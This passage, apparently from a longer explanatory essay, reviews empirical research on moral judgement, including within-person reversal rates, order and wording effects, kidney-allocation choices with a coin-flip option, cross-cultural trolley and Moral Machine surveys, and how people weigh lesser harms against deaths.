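These percentages measure how often people depart from their usual answer, not how often they reverse, so they don't belong in the formula for doubt. Someone who departs from a usual answer 20% of the time has a *pᵢ* of 0.2 or 0.8, and so reverses 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. For a whole population, the reversal rate also depends on how departures are spread across people. If everyone departs 20% of the time, the reversal rate is 32%. If 60% of people never depart and the other 40% depart half the time, the average departure rate is still 20%, but the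 reversal rate falls to 20%.

The measure also makes people look steadier than they are when there are few repetitions. Someone who answers by coin toss six times will usually give one answer more often than the other, and the researcher will take the more frequent one as their usual answer. On average, they will seem to depart from it 34% of the time instead of 50%.

Keswani and colleagues also estimated how hard each pair was for each participant. They used the participant's answers to the other pairs to infer how much weight the participant gave each feature, and then added up the weighted features of each patient. They treated a choice as harder when the two totals were closer. People were less consistent on pairs that were hard by this measure. They were also less consistent if they seemed to consider more features or took longer to answer. Inattention alone would not produce this pattern,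 since careless people presumably answer quickly and make mistakes on easy pairs too.

To find out whether people's weights changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the predictions of each participant's models. Agreement tended to be slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). The researchers then split participants at the median on two measures, how consistent their answers were and how well their models agreed. The largest groups were the 147 people who were stable on both measures and the 153 who were unstable on both.

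Among people with consistent answers, the models grew simpler from session to session, as if these people were relying more on whatever mattered most to them. Another 55 people had inconsistent answers but stable models, as one would expect if their weights were fixed but they faced many close calls. Among people with both inconsistent answers and unstable models, the inferred weights changed considerably. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have treated each pair separately or answered more randomly. Random answering is hard to rule out because it produces different fitted weights in each session even if the person's real weights stay the same.

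The instability also limited how well a program could predict people's choices. Neural networks, each trained on one participant's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's answers together made more errors overall, but its gap between the two groups was 5 points.

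Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person departs from the usual answer 20% of the time for no predictable reason, even a program that knows the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. But these random departures would not make the error grow over time. For the doubly unstable group, a network trained on one session became less accurate the further ahead it had to predict, and this was clear for three of the four sessions used in training. Something about these participants was changing, whether their values, their attention or their patience with the task.

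### Order and wording

A person's answer can also depend on the order of the questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders. People were more likely to judge Switch and Footbridge alike if they saw Footbridge first, and the order affected their judgement of Switch more than their judgement of Footbridge. The effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. Order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect.

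In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case.

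Besides trolley cases, the participants answered questions that differed from each other only in wording. In one, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them, while program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Another version describes the same programs by how many people will die. Earlier research found that people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

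The philosophers showed substantial effects of both order and wording, no smaller than those among other academics. The fifteen-second delay didn't reduce these effects, but such a short time for reflection is weak evidence about what years of thought would do. The effects were also no smaller among people who called themselves experts on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion. The result for people with stable opinions is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to find an idealised function, because some of them had presumably already done years of thinking.

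In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six experiments with 719 participants and found that which of two sacrificial acts people judge more moral can depend on how the researcher asks, even when the methods of asking should be equivalent. A value function that gave each act one number could not fit both rankings.

Most of these experiments compare groups, which makes it hard to know how many individuals are affected. If 60% of people approve of flipping the switch when they see Switch first and 50% when they see Footbridge first, perhaps only 10% would change their answer with the order. But half could also change in one direction and 40% in the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong made this objection to earlier research in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and tested four kinds of framing effect by giving the same people more than one version.

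Order effects are separate from the reversals in the table above. Each participant in that study saw the six dilemmas in the same order in the first two sessions, so a change of order could not have caused a reversal between them. The reversal rate might have been higher if the order had changed each week.

### When people can decline to choose

A forced choice hides another kind of doubt. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked 60 people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney in each of 15 questions. Another 62 people could also choose to flip a coin, and they did so in about 30% of their answers.

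| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – |
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |

If people flip a coin only when they have no preference, forcing them to choose should split those 275 answers evenly, giving the more popular patients about 77% of the votes. When people had to choose, those patients received 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin must have favoured the more popular patient about 71% of the time. They leaned towards one patient but apparently didn't think their leaning should decide who got the kidney.

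In an even starker case the researchers describe, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Nearly everyone who has to choose picks the lighter drinker, but most people would rather flip a coin if they can. Someone who would rather flip a coin, but has to choose, might pick the lighter drinker every week for a year. Their reversal rate would be zero, and a model of their answers would assign them a firm preference, even though they think one drink a week is no reason to let somebody die.

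People may decline to choose for several reasons. The patients may seem too similar, each may be better in some respects, or both may have such strong claims that choosing either is painful. Some people also don't want to "play god". McElfresh and colleagues built mathematical models of several of these reasons and tested them on a larger survey in which each participant answered 40 questions. No single model fitted everyone best. Of those who ever flipped a coin, 27% were best fitted by a model in which people flip when the patients are close in value, and 21% by one in which they flip when both patients are appealing. These classifications are uncertain because each model was fitted to only 20 answers per person, but they make it risky to treat every "undecided" as half a vote for each side.

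Confidence ratings would help, since a person can prefer one patient and be unsure about it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not collect them and recommend that future studies do. They checked indirectly whether people had grown more certain between sessions by looking at rating changes that stayed on the same side of the midpoint. The second rating was more extreme in only 45% of these cases, so they found no sign that certainty had grown.

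### Slips, near ties and revised views

A person may change an answer because of inattention, because the considerations on the two sides are nearly tied, or because their view has changed. A value function should exclude errors caused by inattention, but it should reflect a near tie by giving the two options similar values. A changed view raises the question of whether the function should represent the person's earlier view or the later one.

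The reversal rate cannot distinguish them. If everybody held a firm view but answered at random on 16% of occasions, the rate would be about 15%, the same as in the worked example, without a single undecided person. Other data can help:

| Cause | Where answers change | Time taken | Typical run of six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Easy and hard cases alike | Short | yes, yes, no, yes, yes, yes |
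| Near tie | Hard cases | Long | yes, no, no, yes, no, yes |
| Revised view | Cases that the new reason affects | Either | yes, yes, yes, no, no, no |

A run of identical answers from one person is weak evidence that their view has changed. Someone who answers randomly with a fixed probability *pᵢ* of "yes", and says "yes" three times out of six, has a 10% chance of giving all three "yes" answers at the beginning or all three at the end. An excess of such runs across hundreds of people, though, would be good evidence that views are changing. Asking each question twice in a session, as the kidney study did, provides another check. People who have revised their views should agree with themselves within a session and disagree between sessions, whereas people who find the options nearly tied should be about as inconsistent within a session as between sessions.

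Near ties probably explain more of the changed answers than inattention does. Participants in the kidney study changed their answers most when they found a choice hard and when they took longer over it, and both research teams excluded people who failed attention checks. The role of revised views is harder to assess. Only about a sixth of participants in the dilemma study reported revising their views, and the third session suggests that many of the changes did not last. Researchers could test this more directly by giving some participants arguments against their own answers between sessions, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong propose, and checking whether they reverse their answers more often than the others and keep the new ones. The second choice in the human-shock experiment cannot test this, because someone had already been hurt by then.

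Even a lasting change is not always an improvement. The participants whose kidney choices came to depend on fewer features may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired of reading eight lines about each patient. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell which from a record of choices, and will have to ask people for their reasons. If the participants had worked out their priorities, their latest answers would be the best evidence of what they value, but if they were tired, their first answers would be better.

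Fluctuation in people's answers matters much less when studying a population than when studying one person. Asking one person several times gives a better measure of their stable view. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.66 and the answers are independent, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.85. In a survey that asks 10,000 different people once each, the 95% margin of error for the share who say "yes" is at most about one percentage point. It depends on the combined variance from doubt and disagreement, regardless of how much each contributes. But a larger sample does not remove the effects of question order or wording, so if two countries received the questions in different forms, those effects could be mistaken for a difference in moral views.

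## Differences between people and between countries

Awad and colleagues showed website visitors the Switch, Loop and Footbridge dilemmas in random order, so question order is unlikely to explain differences between countries in their survey. The pictures were the same everywhere, and the text was in one of ten languages. Between June 2017 and March 2019, they collected answers from about 70,000 people in 42 countries, with at least 200 people in each country answering all three questions.

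### The same order in 42 countries

In every country, more people chose to sacrifice one person in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge. The country averages were 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge.

An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had tested the three cases in 19 countries and found Loop ahead of Switch in two countries, though not significantly. Those two samples were small, with a median of 39 people per case. If the true shares are 81% for Switch and 72% for Loop, samples of that size will put Loop ahead by chance about one time in six, so the two exceptions are weak evidence against a common order. With 200 people per case, this would happen less than 2% of the time.

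People's willingness to sacrifice one person varied between countries much more than the order of the dilemmas did. Americans were far more willing than people in China or Japan were, as earlier surveys had found. But the United States is among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones, so comparing only these three exaggerates the difference between East and West. Among countries with large samples, the gap between Switch and Loop was similar, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied, which suggests real differences in how people in different countries see pushing.

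About 20,000 visitors also filled in a survey about themselves. Three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and 73% had been to college. They leaned left and were not very religious. This skew is more likely to distort the levels than the order. If the website attracted mostly young men in one country and a broader public in another, their levels could differ even if their whole populations did not.

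Even a large difference between countries explains little of the disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of people in one country would push and 40% would in another country of the same size. The variance of all the answers is 0.25, and the difference between the countries contributes 0.01 of that, or 4%. The rest comes from doubt and disagreement within each country.

### What a shared order leaves open

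The order of the averages describes countries, and individuals need not follow it. Three very different populations, with shares rounded to whole percentages, would all produce averages of 81%, 72% and 51%:

| Cases in which a person would act | Everyone follows the order | Answers are unrelated | As many exceptions as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 30% | 4% |
| Switch and Loop | 21% | 29% | 49% |
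| Switch only | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| None | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Any other combination | 0% | 28% | 47% |

If everyone follows the order, nobody who would push the large person refuses to flip the switch. If the answers are unrelated, 28% of people break the order by refusing to act in one case but acting in another where fewer people would act. At most 47% of people can break it, because doing so requires refusing in Switch or Loop, and only 19% refuse in Switch and 28% in Loop. Some exceptions would come from doubt, since a person who is nearly undecided about two cases can easily refuse in the more popular one and act in the other. Awad and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can count the exceptions.

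People who agree on the order of the three cases may still disagree about what to do in every one of them. In the model that counts each death as −1, suppose Carla subtracts a further 1 for acting in Switch, 2 in Loop and 3 in Footbridge, while Dan subtracts 5, 10 and 20. Both think pushing is the worst act and flipping the switch in the ordinary case the least bad. But killing one person to save five gains only 4, so Carla acts in all three cases and Dan in none. Carla would push to save more than four people, and Dan only to save more than 21. A shared value function would require them to subtract the same amounts, and the common order of country averages is no evidence that people do.

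### Physical force and using a person as a means

The footbridge dilemma combines physical force with the use of a person as a means. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two by repeating Greene and his colleagues' American experiments in 45 countries. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable a sacrifice was. The researchers sorted the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern groups.

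When the agent had to use physical force, average ratings for the trolley stories were 0.59 points lower in Western countries, 0.85 lower in Eastern ones and 1.10 lower in Southern ones. The main analysis left out 80.6% of the 27,502 participants, most often because they already knew dilemmas of this kind. Including those people changed the three figures only slightly. People also objected to force in parallel stories about a speedboat and swimmers, so the effect does not depend on trolleys.

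In Western countries, physical force lowered the ratings more when the death was also a means of saving others. Bago and colleagues could not establish whether this is true elsewhere. For the Eastern group, the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, was 0.6, meaning the data fitted the absence of this pattern about as well as its presence. Only 323 Eastern participants remained in that analysis after exclusions. Before exclusions, 19% of Eastern participants had found the dilemmas confusing, compared with 9% of Western participants. The Eastern result is therefore too uncertain to be evidence of a cultural difference.

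*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that people in all 45 countries favoured the sacrifice more in Switch than in Footbridge. But Bago and colleagues combined countries into groups for their tests, so the results are much better evidence about the groups than about any one country.

### Beyond the internet

Online surveys leave out people who have no internet access or cannot read a national language. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster interviewed adults in a Nicaraguan village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people, who mostly grow their own food. They told some the trolley stories and others a version in which a man can save five people from stampeding cattle by closing a gate or pushing someone into the gap in a fence.

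In the first round, 94% said they would flip the switch and 78% said they would push the man off the bridge. For the cattle, 94% would close the gate and 62% would push. Nearly all these figures are higher than any country's in the 42-country survey. However, among 47 people who took part twice, the share who would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%, and the researchers could not explain the increase.

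In a second study, 120 villagers rated how good or bad the man's decision was on a five-point scale. The average was 3.70 for the switch and 3.64 for pushing. The published spread of the answers gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.4 points for this difference. The villagers may mind pushing a little more, but a large difference of the kind found in many other populations is unlikely. They also did not judge it worse to call a man into the path of a truck than to stay silent as he walked into it. Abarbanell and Hauser had also found no difference between acting and staying silent in a Maya community in Mexico.

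Many villagers explained their ratings without being asked. Most of these comments were about saving the larger number, but some were about the effect on the community. One person said that burying five people is a lot of work, and another said that the Mayangna are few, so losing five is serious. A small discussion group later agreed that they would always save more people, but would not close the gate if the one person on the other side were a woman.

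By contrast, Sorokowski and colleagues found that the Yali in Papua, Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one man for five. They attributed this largely to fear that the dead man's relatives would take revenge. If a feud is likely to kill two more people, sacrificing one man to save five is likely to lead to three deaths. A Yali respondent could therefore value each life as much as a Nicaraguan villager does and still be less willing to act, because he expects different consequences.

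### Whom a driverless car should spare

The trolley cases vary how somebody dies but keep the people on the tracks anonymous. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to the same website who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail. Visitors chose between two outcomes, each of which killed one group and spared another. The researchers collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

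The program varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. The researchers measured each preference as the probability that visitors spared characters with one attribute minus the probability that they spared characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over the other factors. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. For age, the difference was 0.49. Visitors had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

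Since one group had to die, a difference of 0.49 means that visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time. At least three populations could produce this result:

- Everybody leans towards the young and spares them 75% of the time.
- Three quarters of people always spare the young and one quarter always spare the old.
- About half always spare the young, and the other half have no preference and click at random.

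Asking people the same questions again would help distinguish these populations, but the program drew from about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

A click also does not record how strong a preference is, or whether the visitor thinks it ought to count. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by features such as age. Visitors who agreed had no button to say so, and if they had let the car go straight on every time, this would have shown up as a preference against swerving. A visitor who slightly preferred the executive to the homeless person, but thought it outrageous for a car to act on that preference, could easily have chosen to save the executive because nothing else separated the two. People in the kidney study often flipped a coin when they had that option. Other researchers have since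 built voting systems on the Moral Machine data, starting from the clicks alone.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. An algorithm grouped the countries into three clusters with similar scores on the nine preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. People in the Eastern cluster favoured the young least, and those in the Southern cluster favoured them most. People in the Southern cluster also had an unusually strong preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets than people elsewhere had.

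These comparisons can make the clusters look further apart than they are. The researchers standardised the scores by measuring how far each country was from the average country, relative to how much countries typically vary. A country can score far below average on sparing the young even if its respondents spare them most of the time.

People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries gave more weight to social status. Of the visitors, 492,921 reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. Splitting them by any of these characteristics reversed none of the nine average preferences. For example, both men and women spared women more often than men, but this preference was stronger among women.

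### Age, gender, empathy and impartiality

*Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which men approved of sacrifices more than women did, younger adults more than older ones, and less empathic people more than others. These differences are not the same everywhere. In Nicaragua, men were more willing than women to sacrifice one person in the first study but not in the second. An age difference in a single survey may also be a difference between generations. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that people have come to accept sacrifices like Footbridge more over the past few decades, so older people may have formed their views when fewer people accepted such sacrifices.

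The link with empathy can be weak too. Park and colleagues asked 339 Korean students to judge three stories about killing one person to save more, including the crying baby dilemma. The correlation between approval of the killing and concern for others was −0.13 among healthcare students and −0.10 among the rest, so concern for others accounted for less than 2% of the variance in approval in each group.

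One reason for such a weak link may be that "utilitarian" covers two attitudes. In 2018 Kahane and colleagues proposed measuring them separately, with a questionnaire called the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Four of its statements are about instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. The other five are about impartial beneficence, the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, however distant they are. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of each. The statement about harm is that harming an innocent person is right if it is necessary to help several others, and the one about impartiality is that people must give up a leg if nothing else will save somebody's life.

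Empathic people tend to score higher on impartiality but lower on harm, and a single scale from "deontological" to "utilitarian" would mix these up.

People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas mostly reflect their attitude to instrumental harm. When Park's Korean students judged the stories as outside observers, approval correlated with instrumental harm at 0.41 among healthcare students and 0.20 among the other students. The correlations with impartial beneficence were 0.01 and −0.17. The 45-country project found a similar contrast, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.45 for instrumental harm and 0.05 to 0.20 for impartial beneficence. But when Park's students imagined belonging to the minority in each story, the correlations with impartial beneficence rose to 0.17 and 0.24. This makes sense if impartial people are more willing to make a sacrifice themselves.

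Everett and colleagues used dilemmas in which nobody has to be harmed. In one, 55% of participants thought a woman should spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother instead of rebuilding houses for flood victims. In another, 81% thought a grandmother who had won $2,000 should pay for her grandson's car repair instead of buying mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria.

A value function would need at least one more number to represent a person's preference for their own child over strangers. If a man counts a stranger's death as −1 and his own child's as −10, he would let nine strangers die to save the child. His answers to trolley cases that involve only strangers cannot show this.

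### Whether philosophers agree more

In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 83% of those who took a side on Switch favoured acting, almost the same as the 81% on the website. The match is only approximate, because nearly a quarter of the philosophers took neither side, an option the website did not offer. The similarity suggests that people disagree partly for reasons other than not having thought the cases through, since philosophers should otherwise agree more than others do.

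The survey does not isolate the effect of training, because many philosophers work on subjects far from ethics and people who become philosophers may have had unusual views beforehand. But if studying ethics reliably led people to one answer, the minority should still be smaller among philosophers than among members of the public who responded through a website. Specialists have not converged either; Thomson, for example, changed her mind about Switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found order effects among philosophers, despite their training.

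### Why the order is shared and the levels differ

One explanation of the common order is universal moral grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that all human languages share an inborn structure, and the legal scholar John Mikhail and others have proposed something similar for morality. On this view, people unconsciously break an act down into its causes, aims and side effects, then judge it by inborn rules. If one of these rules forbids killing as a means more strictly than killing as a side effect, people everywhere should object to Loop more than to Switch.

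Awad and colleagues conclude more cautiously from the trolley data that basic cognitive processes explain the order better than cultural norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, which compared English and Chinese respondents, objects that Awad and colleagues offer no evidence for this. A universal pattern can also be learned. Every culture regulates violence between people, as Bago and colleagues note, so children everywhere may learn that pushing someone to his death is especially bad.

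Doubt that the victim's body will stop the boxcar could also produce part of the order, since the plan depends on it in both Loop and Footbridge. By the earlier formula, somebody who gives the plan a 90% chance of working will act in Loop only if she subtracts less than 3.5 for diverting the boxcar, compared with less than 4 in Switch. Somebody who subtracts between 3.5 and 4 will act in Switch but refuse in Loop, even if she sees no moral difference between a means and a side effect. This would happen in every country, because boxcars are equally hard to stop everywhere.

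The evidence for a universal objection to physical force is stronger than the evidence for a full set of inborn rules. Bago and colleagues found the objection in all three groups of countries and in two kinds of story. If people had an inborn rule that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, it should have appeared in the Nicaraguan and Maya communities, but researchers looked for it there and did not find it.

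Awad and colleagues propose relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships, as a cultural explanation for why support for sacrificing one person to save many differs between countries. Everett and colleagues found in four studies, with 2,086 participants in total, that people consistently trust someone less if he endorses harming one person to save many. Losing a friend's trust is worse where friends are hard to replace, so people there may be more reluctant to endorse a sacrifice. But people who can choose their friends freely might compete harder to seem trustworthy, which could make them more reluctant instead.

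The data favour the first possibility. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with willingness to act at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, income and religiosity. Among Asian countries alone, the correlations were 0.83 to 0.95, but the published significance levels imply that only six countries were included. The studies of trust come from Western countries, so we can only assume that endorsing a sacrifice damages a person's reputation elsewhere.

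A rival explanation is collectivism. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* contrasts Western cultures that value independence with Eastern ones that stress harmony and duty, and cites evidence that Chinese participants are less utilitarian than Western ones. But Bago and colleagues found no strong association between collectivism and judgements of the dilemmas. In one study, Russians were less willing than English speakers to sacrifice anyone, but a larger survey found no such difference between Russians and Americans. The evidence for relational mobility is stronger so far, but it too consists of correlations between countries, which may have other causes.

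If social pressure does make people endorse sacrifices less often, it might change what they believe or only what they are willing to say. It has probably changed some people's beliefs, since visitors to an anonymous website have little reason to hide their opinions, but habits of caution may persist when nobody is watching. Researchers could compare anonymous and public answers within one country. If people in societies with low relational mobility endorse sacrifices much more often anonymously than in public, their values may be closer to Americans' than the national averages suggest.

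## How people weigh injuries and smaller harms against a death

Anna and Ben, the two imaginary respondents, agree that death is worse than losing a leg. A hospital manager choosing between two treatments also needs to know how many lost legs are as bad as one death.

An equivalence number is the number of people who would have to suffer a lesser harm for it to be as bad as one person suffering a graver one. Anna, who values a lost leg at −10 and death at −100, has an equivalence number of 10. Ben, who also values death at −100 but a lost leg at −90, has one of about 1.1. If harms to different people simply add up, an equivalence number of *n* means that the lesser harm has 1/*n* the weight of the graver one.

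Researchers can narrow down how many injuries a person considers as bad as one death by varying the number of people on each side of a yes-or-no question until the person's answer changes. They can also ask for the number directly, which health economists call the person trade-off. This takes only one question, but respondents have to give a figure that most of them have probably never thought about.

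### Broken legs and bruises on the track

Most trolley studies put deaths on both sides. *Your Money or Your Life* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2013) also tested lesser harms. Each of 546 online volunteers, mostly British, read one of ten stories about a runaway coal trolley. In the Switch versions a visitor could pull a lever, and in the Footbridge versions he could push a large miner off a bridge. The harm to the miners ranged from death to bruising, and one pair of stories had rucksacks on the track instead of people. The table shows the percentage of participants who said that acting was not morally wrong.

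| Harm | Pull the lever | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 85% | 18% |
| Loss of legs | 86% | 23% |
| Broken legs | 89% | 28% |
| Severe bruising, weeks in bed | 83% | 14% |
| Crushed phone and laptop | 92% | 70% |

Differences in severity among the four injuries did not significantly affect judgements of either the lever or the push. The study of English and Chinese respondents also found no effect of severity.

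In every story, the five and the one faced the same harm, so the answers don't show how bad people think a bruise is compared with a death. But they do help to show what kind of objection people have to pushing. In the earlier model, a person counts each death as −1 and subtracts *f* for pushing. Suppose a severe bruise counts as −0.01. Pushing one man to spare five others a bruise then gains only 0.04, so somebody with an *f* of 2 would refuse, even though she would push a man to his death to save five lives. If people subtracted a fixed amount for pushing, approval should fall as the injuries become milder. It didn't clearly fall, although with only about 55 people per story the figures are imprecise.

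People may multiply a harm by some factor *w* when the agent inflicts it by pushing, rather than subtract a fixed penalty for pushing. Pushing one person to spare five the same harm would then be better whenever *w* is below 5, whether the harm is a death or a bruise. But the figures would also be the same across harms if a fifth of people had no objection to pushing and everyone else refused whatever the benefit.

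People seem to object mainly to pushing a person, since 70% accepted pushing a rucksack. Acceptance still differed by 22 percentage points between the lever and the push. Disbelief may explain some of this gap, because Gold and colleagues told readers that the phone and laptop were just heavy enough to stop a trolley full of coal.

In a second study's scenario, a faulty camera was about to show five naked sauna guests on the internet. Peter could switch to a camera showing one guest, or shove someone in front of the lens. Depending on the version, the exposure would lead to assassination by religious extremists, the loss of a job, the loss of a £10,000 contract or extreme distress. More people accepted the switch than the shove for every type of harm. But the type of harm can make some difference, since only 50% accepted the switch when the harm was distress, compared with 70% for a lost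 job and 78% for a lost contract.

### Ratios and risks

Changing how many people die can help decide between the multiplier and the two fixed camps. In experiments by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, described in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, participants rated their confidence that somebody should carry out a plan to stop a terrorist attack, knowing it would kill bystanders. Most were confident that he should not kill 99 people to save 100, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two.

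Different people answered each version, but if the groups were similar, at least some people would both refuse to kill 99 and agree to kill one, because two majorities must overlap. In that case, the population can't consist entirely of people who only count lives and people who never kill.

Another experiment tested whether the ratio or the difference between lives saved and lives taken matters. Average confidence was nearly identical for killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, and 100 to save 200. Someone who subtracts a fixed 4 for killing would refuse in the case of 1 and 2, where the gain is one life, but agree in the case of 100 and 200, where it is 100 lives. With a multiplier, killing *K* people to save *N* is better than doing nothing if

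*N*/*K* > *w*

so only the ratio matters. This also fits the flat figures for pushing miners.

Nelkin and colleagues interpret the results as evidence for threshold deontology, the view that people have rights against being harmed, but that a large enough benefit can override those rights. Philosophers who hold this view usually set the threshold at preventing a catastrophe, such as the destruction of a city. The participants seem to have set it much lower, at around two lives saved for each life taken.

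Doubt about whether the plan will work could also produce a threshold. If somebody thinks the plan will save people with probability *q*, killing is better only if *N*/*K* is greater than *w*/*q*. A person who thinks killing is no worse than letting die (*w* = 1), but gives the plan an even chance, will therefore refuse at any ratio below 2, and so will someone who is certain the plan will work but counts a killing twice. When the choice is to kill 99 to save 100, a 2% doubt about the plan is enough to make killing the worse option. Nelkin and colleagues mention evidence that people often replace the certainty in a story with their own lower probabilities, so part of the observed threshold may come from beliefs about the plan rather than beliefs about rights.

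Researchers can also state the risks explicitly. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, define the expected ratio as

(number who may be saved × probability of saving them) / (number who may die × probability of killing them)

When the risk of harm varied, people's confidence followed this ratio. They were about as willing to accept a 1% chance of killing 100 people as the certain death of one. But their answers also depended on the chance of success. On average, they favoured killing four people to save five for certain but opposed killing four for a 1% chance of saving 500, although the expected ratio is 1.25 in both cases. A value function that simply multiplies values by probabilities, as Anna and Ben did with their gambles, would treat the two plans alike.

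People's answers also depend on how high a risk ends up, not just on how much it rises. *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (2021) found that participants were confident that somebody should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0 to 25% to save two people, but also confident that he should not raise it from 75% to 100%, although both add one expected death. When participants had to choose between raising the risk from 0 to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, they showed no significant preference. The first option adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second only 0.2, so it appears that many people would accept 3.6 more expected deaths to avoid making a death certain.

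### When no number is large enough

Varying the numbers and risks in a dilemma shows how people trade deaths against deaths. To compare deaths with lesser harms, Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, asked Americans to read about a doctor who could afford one new operating room. Each quarter, the room could treat either ten patients with a grave illness or a larger number with a milder one. Participants either typed the smallest number of milder cases that would justify choosing them (the equivalence number) or ticked a statement that no number would be enough. Of 127 participants, 77 remained after attention and comprehension checks.

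The four conditions were acute appendicitis, which kills without treatment; a meningioma, here a benign growth that causes constant headaches; a damaged knee that aches for an hour a day and often gives way; and a cyst on the hand that hurts slightly about once a month. The table shows how many participants said no number was enough.

| Ten patients with | Against meningioma | Against damaged knee | Against cyst |
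|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Meningioma | – | 56% | 82% |
| Damaged knee | – | – | 86% |

Full aggregation is the view that enough small harms always outweigh a grave one. On this view, participants should have given a number for every pair, but only 3% did. Another 39% never gave a number, and the remaining 58% gave one for some pairs but not others. Kneer and Viehoff count this last group as supporters of partial aggregation, the view that lesser harms can add up to outweigh a graver one only if they are serious enough by comparison.

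Nearly everyone refused to trade lives for cysts, which makes that refusal hard to dismiss, but the refusals are less convincing when the two harms are closer in severity. Over half of participants would leave any number of people with failing knees untreated to free ten others from headaches. Some may really believe this, but others may have disliked trading some patients off against others, or found it easier to tick a statement than to think of a number. Earlier studies, which Kneer and Viehoff criticise for their samples and wording, found that between a third and just over half of people refused.

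In another experiment, 109 people considered a traveller who had one dose of antidote and could save either of two women dying from snake bites. If the traveller saved Ms Jones, she could also cure Mr Jones's headache. When the headache would pass in half an hour anyway, 55% said she should flip a coin. When Mr Jones instead had a chronic illness that would cause a mild headache about once a week, only 22% chose the coin, and 67% wanted her to save Ms Jones. A value function that gave even a tiny weight to the brief headache, and none to fair chances, would always save Ms Jones.

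### From five answers to one weight

Suppose a researcher asks five respondents how many people would have to lose a leg for it to be as bad as one death, and they answer 2, 5, 10, 1,000 and "no number". To use these answers in a value function, the researcher has to combine them into a single weight, and several reasonable methods give very different results.

| Method | Equivalence number | Weight of a leg (death = 1) |
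|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four numbers, leaving out the refusal | 254 | 0.004 |
| Median, counting the refusal as the highest answer | 10 | 0.10 |
| Mean of the five weights, counting the refusal as zero | 6.2 | 0.16 |

The last method converts the answers into weights of 1/2, 1/5, 1/10, 1/1,000 and 0, and averages them. If a safety programme could prevent either one death or the loss of 100 legs, a planner who used the mean of the numbers would prevent the death, while either of the other methods would favour saving the legs. With eight legs at stake, only the mean of the weights would favour saving the legs.

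The mean depends heavily on extreme answers. If the person who said 1,000 had said a million, the mean would have risen from 254 to about 250,000. But the person who said that no number was enough, and who presumably felt most strongly, has no influence on it. The researcher could include that person by replacing the refusal with a large number, but the mean would then depend mostly on which number the researcher picked.

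Averaging the weights has the opposite bias. The respondent who said 2 contributes 0.5 to the total weight of 0.801, and answering 1,000 has almost the same effect as refusing.

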